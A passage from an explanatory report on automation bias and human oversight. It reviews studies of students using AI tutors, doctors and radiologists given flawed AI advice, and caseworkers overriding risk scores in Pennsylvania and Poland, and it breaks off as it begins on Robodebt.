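*Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students' Higher-Order Thinking?* pools 29 experiments and quasi-experiments and finds a similar split, but its overall result is much more favourable. On average, AI improved students' higher-order thinking, such as analysis and reasoning, by 0.61 standard deviations. The gain was 0.86 among students who were good at managing their own learning and 0.28 among those who were not. Both groups gained, so the results contradict any general claim that AI harms thinking.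 But they average over very different uses of AI, so they do not show that unrestricted access is harmless.

### Tutors that hold back the answer

Defenders of AI in schools reply that a well-designed tutor avoids the harm, and the Turkish experiment partly supports them. Other studies have found gains. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a mathematics experiment with 274 people, in which those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. A group with no help is easier to outperform than the Turkish control group, which had textbooks and notes. No More Marking, a British company that runs school assessments, describes a trial in which students did about as well with a human-supervised AI tutor as with human tutors, and better than with fixed hints.

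The rules for using an AI tool may matter as much as the model. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes a mentoring scheme for disadvantaged students in which the AI was not allowed to give answers and focused on strategy and reflection. The researchers conclude that AI can help students regulate their own learning under such conditions.

It is hard to keep students using a tutor like this. Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers demotivated weaker students and made them more dependent on the system. The Turkish pupils could not open other websites, and a teacher and a member of staff watched them to enforce this. At home, a pupil who finds the tutor tiresome can open ChatGPT instead, and Estonian students already complain that their learning app asks too many questions. Adults also use AI when told not to. In the first two pilots for the Trio experiment,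 35% and then about 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even though the second pilot gave clearer warnings.

So a tutor that holds back answers can prevent the harm when somebody supervises its use, but it is much less certain that it does so when students are free to choose.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

Another reply is that not every skill is worth keeping, and long division is the usual example. Maier and colleagues argue that the harm depends on whether people hand over the work the task is meant to teach.

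Shen and Tamkin make a similar distinction. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because a programmer can fix a syntax error with a quick search, and they expect remembering syntax to matter less. They kept the questions on concepts, reading code and debugging, which a programmer needs in order to check what an AI has written. Some effort is also wasted. In one pilot, people without AI struggled with Python syntax that had nothing to do with Trio, so the researchers added hints for everyone in the main study.

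People may also be able to use AI more safely for skills they already have. *How students use generative AI for software testing* observed students with previous training in testing, and those who relied more heavily on AI did not write worse tests. This result concerns the quality of their work with AI and does not show whether they would keep their own skill after years of using it.

Bastani and colleagues reject the comparison with calculators for much the same reasons as Ibrahim and colleagues do. In *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that people who use AI as a crutch may not build the skills they need to use it effectively later.

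The two sides disagree less than it seems, because both can accept that people should keep the skills they need to catch errors that matter. A bookkeeper may no longer need to add up a column by hand, but she needs a rough sense of the total to notice an invoice with a misplaced decimal point. It is hard to know in advance which skills people will need to catch such errors, and none of these experiments identifies them.

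### Attempting first, explaining and working unaided

Of the ways to practise with AI help, requiring learners to attempt a problem before getting help has the best experimental support. GPT Tutor combined this requirement with small hints and verified solutions, and the package prevented the loss in exam scores but did not improve them. None of these studies tested the requirement on its own.

The evidence for explaining is more mixed, partly because the term covers both writing explanations and reading them. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, writing justifications improved students' decisions, at least while they were writing them. Reading an explanation is less demanding. Maier and colleagues cite work in which explanations from an AI assistant supported learning more than answers alone. The five programmers who asked for explanations of their code also did well, but they chose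 to ask, so the explanations may not be the reason.

One experiment supports giving people feedback on how much help they request, but the benefit was small and statistically fragile. The same experiment provided no support for awarding people points for requesting less help.

Regular work without AI is still a proposal, but it has a precedent in aviation, where the American regulator advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they could still fly safely when it failed. The Turkish pupils and the Trio programmers also learned more in sessions without AI than in sessions with an unrestricted assistant. But none of the studies here compared people who always had AI with people who regularly worked without it. A school or employer has good reason to try scheduling unaided work, but will have to guess how often people need it.

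## Doctors trained in AI who received wrong advice

Doctors know their subject far better than the pupils and volunteers in most experiments on AI advice, and some have also had training in AI. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial to test whether such doctors still follow ChatGPT when it is wrong, and they ran it in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Doctors whose advice included planted errors made clearly worse diagnoses than doctors whose advice had none.

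### Twenty hours of training and six written cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. The trial required at least 10 hours of training, including hands-on practice in prompting and evaluation, according to a copy of its registry record on the website Syfrah (2025). Both are far longer than the four minutes that the Estonian students spent reading.

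Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each case, as well as conventional medical resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive unaltered recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT's recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

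For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three other doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
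| Right diagnosis chosen as most likely | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The two rows are not independent, because the overall score depends heavily on the choice of most likely diagnosis. The best choice earned 2 points in an earlier registration, also called *Trust or Verify?* (2025), but 18 in the later record, where every other correct item earned at most 1. The second row is therefore easier to interpret.

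Assuming the errors affected only the cases that contained them, doctors chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of those cases, either because they recognized that the AI's advice was wrong or because they never looked at it.

### What the trial leaves open

Every participant had taken the course, so the trial does not measure the effect of training. That would have required giving the same flawed recommendations to untrained doctors, who might have done much worse or just as badly. The trial does show that 20 hours of training, including critical evaluation, did not fully protect doctors from being misled by flawed advice.

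It also compares wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the announcement of a talk at a Saudi university, describes the 14-point drop as relative to "unassisted physicians", but the comparison group also had ChatGPT. Some of the difference must come from the right advice that the group given wrong advice did not get.

An earlier trial by the same team gives a rough idea of how much. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* involved 60 doctors. KAUST reports a gain of 27.5 percentage points in diagnostic accuracy and credits it to an "AI literacy intervention". But according to the trial's registration (Akhtar 2025, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*), all the doctors had the AI training, and they differed in whether they had access to ChatGPT.

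In the trial with wrong advice, a 14-point difference over six cases amounts to about 28 points on the three flawed ones, almost exactly what access to ChatGPT added in the earlier trial. Doctors with wrong advice may therefore have done about as well on those cases as they would have without ChatGPT. This is only a rough guess, because the two trials involved different doctors. The comparison matters because a hospital deciding whether to allow ChatGPT needs to know how doctors perform without it.

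### Experience in reading scans

Years of medical practice might be enough to help doctors catch wrong AI advice, even if 20 hours of training in AI is not. The best-known test of this is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

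| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would hardly have noticed the difference in expertise.

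These figures compare mammograms where the AI's suggestion was right with those where it was wrong, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done on their own. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was also simulated and that its figures do not carry over directly to practice.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems. The study used real false alarms from a commercial program that looks for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries of the brain). Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with the program and once without, at least four weeks apart.

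Without the program, the three inexperienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings that there was no aneurysm where the program had raised a false alarm. With it, they were certain in only 7. For the moderately experienced radiologists, the number fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance, and for the very experienced it stayed at 19.

The inexperienced radiologists also gained the most. They found 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with the program. A department that kept the program from junior staff to protect them from false alarms would therefore lose its largest benefit. But the study had only three radiologists at each level, so one unusually careful person could change the results.

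All the program's errors in this experiment were false alarms. Many of the radiologists assumed that its makers had designed it to miss as little as possible. They worried little about what it might overlook, but another experiment suggests that they should have worried more.

Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten mammography readers read 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, when the AI had missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. But on healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers were right more often with it (39%) than without it (21%).

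Expertise seems to offer less protection against what an AI leaves out than against what it wrongly adds. A false alarm marks a spot that the reader can examine and dismiss, but a missed cancer has no mark to check. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked only very slightly less closely at the cancers the AI had missed (0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47), so they may have looked at the right place and trusted the AI when it marked nothing. Because everyone read without AI first, some other change between the two rounds could also have contributed.

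### Doctors and fluent explanations

A chatbot gives reasons that a doctor can compare with what she already knows. In a *Nature Medicine* study of nearly 800 participants, Orson Xu and colleagues tested whether this helps in diagnosing skin conditions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that wrong advice with a fluent explanation lowered the accuracy of lay people but not that of primary care physicians. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

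This looks more reassuring than the Pakistani trial, but the two results may be more consistent than they seem, because doctors given wrong advice can do much worse than colleagues given good advice and still do no worse than they would alone.

In Xu's study, doctors also deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, especially if the suggestion came with an explanation. Kim and colleagues told their radiologists to look at the program's marks first, which may have made the false alarms more persuasive. A hospital can reorder what its software shows much faster than it can make its doctors more experienced.

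In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. They kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they had been right and the model was wrong, and 35.7% of the time when they had been wrong and the model was right. The difference between these rates, their discrimination, was about 29 percentage points, compared with 14 in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues re-analysed, although the two studies did not count in exactly the same way.

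The doctors' behaviour changed sharply when the model's advice came with a supporting citation.

| Advice | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a citation | 92% | 66% | 26 points |
| With a citation | 35% | 23% | 12 points |

Doctors accepted most advice that came with a citation, including most of the bad advice, and rejected most advice that came without one, including most of the good advice. Citations seem mainly to have made them less critical. The researchers grouped the answers by whether they had a citation, so the cited answers may also have been more convincing in other ways.

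Doctors sometimes follow an AI's advice even when they recognise that it is wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainees in breast imaging saw misleading AI estimates of a patient's risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up the program's findings because of possible legal consequences, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm.

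This complicates the common proposal to hold users accountable for their own decisions. In the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch said that automation bias can decrease if users feel accountable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists accountability among the factors with which the bias appears to vary. But if a radiologist expects more trouble for ignoring a false alarm than for ordering a needless scan, holding her accountable will make her follow the AI more often.

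Little of this may be specific to AI. Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice written by humans and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried. Doctors have always had colleagues who make mistakes, so a hospital might do better to teach them how to weigh any second opinion than to warn them about machines. However, a single AI program can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

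### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

Expertise can protect doctors against wrong AI advice only if they keep it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors at four Polish centres became worse at finding adenomas without AI after working with it. Adenomas are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and the AI marks suspected ones on the video during the examination.

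The centres introduced the AI at the end of 2021 and then used it only on some dates. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5).

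This difference is serious for patients, but the AI may not have caused it. The study had no comparison centre that went without AI over the same months, and the patients before and after were different people. The doctors also became much busier, with colonoscopies rising from 795 to 1,382, including 734 with AI. A doctor in a hurry can miss an adenoma without having lost any skill.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. Chance could explain that gap. But if AI helps doctors find adenomas, as its makers intend, the rate should have risen, unless the patients or the working conditions had changed as well.

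Even if the AI was responsible, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. Doctors who had become used to marks on the screen may simply have searched less actively on days without them. That would harm patients just as much, but a few weeks of work without AI might reverse it. The researchers did not test this, so the study is better evidence that detection fell than that doctors had lost the skill.

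### Being told about errors and meeting them

The radiologists in both the mammography and the aneurysm experiments began with examples in which the AI was right. Kim and colleagues did this to build trust in the program. Software demonstrations that show only successes could easily have the same effect on hospital staff.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. All the participants heard that the aid could make mistakes, but only half saw it give wrong diagnoses during practice. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant information people looked up before accepting a diagnosis.

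People who had seen the aid fail checked more, but their checks were still incomplete. The experiment did not establish that they followed fewer wrong diagnoses, because only a few participants followed any, and 24 people were too few to show a difference. Measuring checks has an advantage over many later measures, because looking up a reading before accepting a diagnosis is different from rejecting it. More checking therefore need not lead people to reject more good advice, as they did in Estonia.

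The closest test with a language model is Shaw and Nave's experiment with feedback, in which people saw the chatbot's errors as they worked and became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But they were also paid, and they were not professionals.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a more recent trial, which tested whether it helps to tell doctors how reliable an AI is. In the trial, 72 AI-trained doctors used ChatGPT-5.1 to diagnose six written cases, three of which came with planted errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and accuracy rating based on the average of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9).

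A traffic light shows a doctor which recommendation to doubt, which a course or a general warning can't do. But the light works only when the other models do not make the same mistake. The researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so three models without those errors had a good chance of detecting them. When a disease is rare or a case description is misleading, all the models may make the same mistake, and a green light would then make the doctor less likely to check. The trial also does not show whether doctors judged any better after the lights were removed.

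Some medical schools are starting to combine both approaches. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. Because the pilot included both parts, it can't show whether the practice adds anything to the lecture, and none of these medical trials compares the two directly.

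The evidence for letting doctors encounter AI failures in practice sessions therefore comes from one small experiment with a simulated spacecraft and from puzzles solved by lay people. A hospital could still reasonably try it, because it costs little and the hospital may already have the cases it needs. Kim and colleagues found their false alarms by searching the records of a Munich practice that routinely uses the program. Missed cancers take longer to collect because they are discovered only at a later examination, but they are the errors experienced readers most need to practise on.

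## Caseworkers and risk scores in Pennsylvania and Poland

Like radiologists, staff in public agencies feel pressure to follow a computer's score when they disagree with it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the people who screen reports of child neglect often went against the score, and did so more often when it was wrong. Staff in Polish job centres could also change the computer's result, but hardly ever did.

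### A score from 1 to 20

When someone reports suspected neglect to Allegheny County's hotline, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. The screener knows what the caller said and can look the family up in county records, which hold hundreds of pieces of data. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has condensed these records into a single score.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a version of the tool that used two statistical models. One estimated the chance that the county would later remove the child from the home, and the other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again. Both used data on everyone connected with the report, including their contact with child welfare, public benefits, the courts and mental health services. The tool turned each probability into a score from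 1 to 20 and showed the screener the highest score for any child in the report.

If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". The screener could still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval. At lower scores, screeners could decide for themselves. The county has to investigate reports of physical injury or sexual abuse regardless of the score.

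Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. But according to *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, an article from the US National Criminal Justice Association, the tool predicts whether the child will enter foster care. Officials decide whether to place a child in foster care, so a family they watch closely may get a high score without being more dangerous.

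### Wrong scores from a technical fault

Some time after the launch, some database queries were found to have returned zero when the family did have a record, so the calculation could leave out earlier contact with child welfare, for example. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were much too low or too high.

The fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues study how screeners responded to wrong scores about real children, which would have been unethical to test in an experiment. They recalculated the correct score for each report and compared it with the score shown and the screener's decision. They analysed 11,802 reports, excluding those the county had to investigate by law.

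The screeners took the tool into account but did not simply follow its score. They sent about 45% of reports for investigation both before and after the tool was introduced, but they chose different ones. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports with the mandatory label | 66% |
| Reports with the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |
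| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was correct or too high | about 30% |

Screeners went against 34% of all mandatory labels and 43% of the mistaken ones. Because the 34% includes the mistaken labels, the rate for correct labels must be lower than 34%. If one label in five was mistaken, screeners went against about 32% of the correct ones, which is 11 percentage points below the rate for mistaken ones. But going against a correct label isn't necessarily an error, since a screener may know, for instance, that a colleague has just investigated the same family.

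The difference was much larger when the score was too low. Screeners investigated about the same share of reports that should have had the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

This is the reverse of the pattern among the mammography readers, who were misled more by the AI's omissions than by its false alarms. When a score was too low, screeners still had the caller's story and the family's file, and they had to deal with the call anyway. They also needed nobody's approval to investigate a low-scoring report. They were worse at correcting scores that were too high, and clearly corrected them only in the highest group. They may have feared leaving a child in danger more than sending a social worker unnecessarily.

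The recalculated score is what the tool should have displayed, and does not establish how much danger the child was in. But what happened after the investigations supports the screeners' choices. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county accepted more than half of the families for services when that score was too low, compared with 15% of the other families.

Part of this agreement may come from hindsight. The recalculated scores used later records, and records change as a case develops, for example when the agency identifies a different adult as the perpetrator. A family could therefore get a higher recalculated score because of what an investigation had found. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the fault.

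Screeners may not have recognised that a score was wrong. They may just have given weight to other evidence, which tended to agree with the correct score. Staff presumably didn't discover the fault, since the researchers suggest they might have done so if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. Screeners limited the damage in individual cases, but somebody still had to find and repair the fault.

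### Racial disparities and the tool's critics

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues examined how the screeners' decisions affected Black and white families. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), decisions based on the score alone would have been racially biased, and workers reduced the bias by overriding erroneous decisions.

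Cheng and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with the tool alone, but a county deciding whether to introduce such a tool needs to know how workers with it compare with workers without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after the tool's introduction, the share of reports investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on another child protection agency's use of a risk score, found that giving workers the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Workers may have used a low score in place of stereotypes they had relied on when they had nothing else to compare a family with.

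So workers and the tool may each correct some of the other's bias, in which case removing either could make the disparities worse. But the field experiment's researchers caution that agencies with different families or staff might not see the same reduction.

Richard Wexler of the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform argues in MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports* that such tools build existing biases into a program and magnify them. The article also reports that, according to an impact evaluation of Allegheny County's tool, accuracy rose for children the county investigated but may have fallen slightly for those it did not. The county acknowledges in its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) that the evaluation's methods are less robust than a randomised trial.

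Erin Dalton, who directs the county's Department of Human Services, defends the tool by arguing that without it, staff have to make about 15,000 such decisions a year with very imperfect information. An ethical analysis that the county published also found the tool appropriate, largely because it was more accurate than earlier methods. Those methods rarely rely on judgement alone. About two-thirds of American states use a version of a risk questionnaire that staff complete by hand, and most of the others have checklists, according to a review of the evidence by Allegheny County (2024).

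In 2022, the Associated Press raised concerns about the tool's effect on racial disparities. Allegheny County disputed parts of the article, and so did the Carnegie Mellon researchers whose work it described. The county still presents the tool as part of its screening process. Los Angeles County and several counties in Colorado also use decision aids in child welfare.

### Three profiles for unemployed people in Poland

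In 2014, the Polish government introduced a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups. Job centres could not afford to help everyone, and the labour ministry wanted uniform rules for dividing their money. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives the approximate size of each group and the help its members could get.

| Profile | Share of unemployed people | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I, close to finding work | 2% to 5% | Little needed, but sometimes training vouchers or money to start a business |
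| II, in need of support | about two-thirds | The widest range of programmes |
| III, far from finding work | about 30% | Very little in practice |

According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the program chose a profile using the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as the person's age, education and time out of work, came from existing records. A counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview.

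Counsellors asked questions that sounded open, but had to match the replies to fixed answers. When someone explained why it was hard to take a job, the counsellor chose from a list of 22 answers, which did not include homelessness or a criminal record. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list so that people could not tailor their replies to it. The program added up points for the chosen answers and proposed a profile.

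Counsellors could change the profile, but they had to type in a justification. The program recorded every change and displayed a message in green to remind them of this. Unemployed people had no right of appeal, and some did not know they had a profile.

The scoring itself was poor. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), concluded from ministry documents that the data were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied the statistical model and fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance. One assumption was that about 60% of people should end up in profile II, and the ministry adjusted the formula to produce that share without a statistical analysis of what people needed.

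### How often counsellors changed a profile

According to ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite, counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. The later paper confirms this only for the first half-year, when counsellors accepted 99.4% of the program's results. By the end of that period, about half of the counsellors had not changed a single profile, and in nearly a third of job centres nobody had changed one. Changes probably became more common later, but the overall share stayed below 4%.

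AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Writing the justification for a change also took time, and the ministry could inspect it.

In 2019, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues surveyed one staff member at each of 190 job centres about what they did when a profile seemed wrong. About 58% said they always or mostly corrected it, 9% did so about half the time, and 33% mostly or always left it alone. If most staff usually corrected profiles that seemed wrong but changed fewer than 4% of profiles overall, either few profiles seemed wrong or staff had another way to correct them.

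Counsellors could also influence the result, because they chose which answers to enter. Someone might say he would commute for three hours a day if the pay was good enough, and the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as being willing to commute. One counsellor recorded "too much competition" as the obstacle for homeless people whose main problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Counsellors also described making sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III, whatever the program calculated.

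*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) lists such workarounds among the reasons counsellors critical of the program rarely overrode it. A workaround may get someone the right help, but it hides the counsellor's disagreement from anyone trying to improve the system. It can also do harm, as it probably did to homeless people placed in a group that received almost no help.

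### The end of the Polish scheme

Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and warned that it could lead to unfair treatment. Single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in profile III. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted changes.

The ministry had kept the scoring rules secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights organisation, won access to them in court. The Human Rights Commissioner then challenged the law before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified what data the program could use, instead of leaving this to the government. The ruling did not depend on whether the profiles were accurate or whether counsellors corrected them. The government responded by abolishing profiling in 2019.

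### The conditions of work compared

The two agencies' override rates are not directly comparable, because Allegheny's 34% covers only reports with the mandatory label, while Poland's 0.58% covers everyone with a profile. Still, the difference is large enough to make the working conditions worth comparing.

Screeners had better information beyond the score than Polish counsellors did. They heard the caller's account, and they could see the correct data in the county's records even when the tool had used wrong data. Polish counsellors met the person face to face, but much of what they learned came from the same short questionnaire that produced the score, so they had little independent evidence to check it against.

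The counsellors also had very little time. In December 2014, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question they had to ask. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, and one understaffed job centre interviewed 60 to 70 people a day. De-Arteaga and colleagues give no comparable figures for Allegheny, but they mention that screeners had time to inspect the records.

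Both agencies made it harder to disagree with the program than to agree with it. In Allegheny, a screener needed approval only when choosing not to investigate a report labeled mandatory, and a supervisor at the same agency could give it. In Poland, caseworkers had to write a reason, which the ministry might read, every time they changed the program's result, but not when they accepted it.

The Polish ministry was right to want records of changes, since nobody can oversee a system without them, but it was wrong to require reasons only for disagreement. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, students had to justify both accepting and rejecting suggestions, and they became much better at telling good suggestions from bad. A job centre could ask for a short reason in a random sample of cases, whether or not the counsellor changed the profile, so that changing it would create no more paperwork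 than accepting it.

Feedback was incomplete in both places. In Pennsylvania, a social worker visits the family and finds out whether it needs help only if a screener sends the report for investigation. Otherwise, a mistake may come to light only if someone calls again. In Poland, the audit office concluded that the lack of support helped to keep people in profile III unemployed. Someone whom the program had wrongly classed as hard to employ could therefore remain out of work, which would make the classification look correct.

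Experience is less likely to explain the difference. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners had learned to make decisions before they had a score, but many Polish counsellors had also worked without one before 2014. Experience may still be necessary, even if it is not enough. The Allegheny tool has been in use since 2016, and screeners hired since then may never have practised reading a family's records without a score. The researchers asked whether such staff would correct errors as well as the earlier screeners did, but could not test it.

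Because there are only two agencies and they differ in so many ways, nobody can tell which condition mattered most. *How Context Matters*, a recent study of the Polish counsellors, groups the influences on their oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. It argues that earlier research concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected these conditions. That criticism is fair for most laboratory experiments on AI advice, where participants have no supervisor, no caseload and no reason to fear an inspection.

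### What staff have to answer for

Whether accountability reduces automation bias depends on what people are accountable for. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for their accuracy.

Polish counsellors had to justify overriding the software's result, but not accepting a wrong one. Job centres also received extra money if they scored well on efficiency, and could pay part of it to staff as bonuses. This gave counsellors a reason to offer programmes to the people most likely to find work. Neither the bonuses nor the rule on overrides rewarded counsellors for putting people in the right profile.

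Screeners in Allegheny were responsible for the decision about the child, and the county told them to use the score alongside their own expertise. This is closer to accountability for accuracy, although the researchers did not measure how accountable screeners felt. That responsibility could also have made them more defensive, because a screener who leaves a high-scoring family alone has more to explain if something goes wrong. But screeners went against a third of the mandatory labels, so any such fear cannot have dominated their decisions.

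Telling professionals that they are accountable may not change much. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights, and imposing accountability on them made no significant difference to their performance. A difference appeared only when a later analysis separated out the pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance. Feeling accountable may make pilots more careful, or it may simply be more common among pilots who are already careful. In either case, an agency should not expect much from adding a line about responsibility to its staff handbook.

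### How to read an override rate

A formula separates the corrections in an override rate from the mistakes:

o = e × h + (1 − e) × f

Here o is the override rate, e is the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong, h is the share of wrong recommendations that staff change, and f is the share of right ones that they change. An agency usually knows only o. But because f can't be negative, h can't exceed o divided by e. This limits how many errors staff can have corrected openly.

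For the Polish rate of 0.58%, the limit depends heavily on how often the program was wrong.

| Share of profiles that were wrong | Most that counsellors could have corrected by overriding |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | all |
| 5% | 12% |
| 20% | 3% |

The 0.58% rate is worrying because flaws in the scoring and complaints from job centres make it very unlikely that the program was almost perfect, though nobody knows how many profiles were wrong. If the program had been almost perfect, staff who caught every error could have produced the same rate. The limit also does not cover corrections that counsellors made by choosing different answers.

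A high override rate can also hide bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This helped widen the racial gap in who went to jail. In Allegheny, overrides seem to have narrowed racial disparities, but counting overrides would not have revealed this difference.

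To find out whether its staff are correcting errors, an agency has to estimate h and f separately. De-Arteaga and colleagues could do something like this because they could recalculate the scores. Most agencies could instead have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the score or the first decision. The sample should include accepted recommendations as well as changed ones, because the errors staff missed are among the accepted ones. The agency should also compare the results for different groups of people.

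If the review finds many errors, caseworkers can't do much about them. A Polish counsellor could change one person's profile, but not the formula, which was designed to put 60% of people in the same group. Only senior officials could change the formula, and they may fail to act on evidence that a system is wrong, as officials did in Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair.

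## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian government scheme that used a computer program to demand money back from people who had received welfare benefits. The program compared records, divided a year's pay by the number of fortnights and calculated a debt, which is simple automation rather than machine learning. The scheme is still relevant to the oversight of AI because the people in charge had to find out whether a computer's results were right in hundreds of thousands of cases they would never see. They failed to do so, although anyone could have checked the method on paper.

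The Dutch tax authority used a more complex tool, a statistical model that learned from past cases which childcare benefit claims its staff should examine. *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of a Parliament of Australia committee report, uses that term both for systems that make a decision, as Robodebt mostly did, and for systems that only recommend one to an official, as the Dutch model did. In both countries, government lawyers warned of problems years before ministers stopped them.

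### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so someone who loses a job can get help straight away, whatever they earned earlier in the year. But the tax office's figures came from employers, who often gave only a total for the financial year. Robodebt spread that total evenly over the fortnights.

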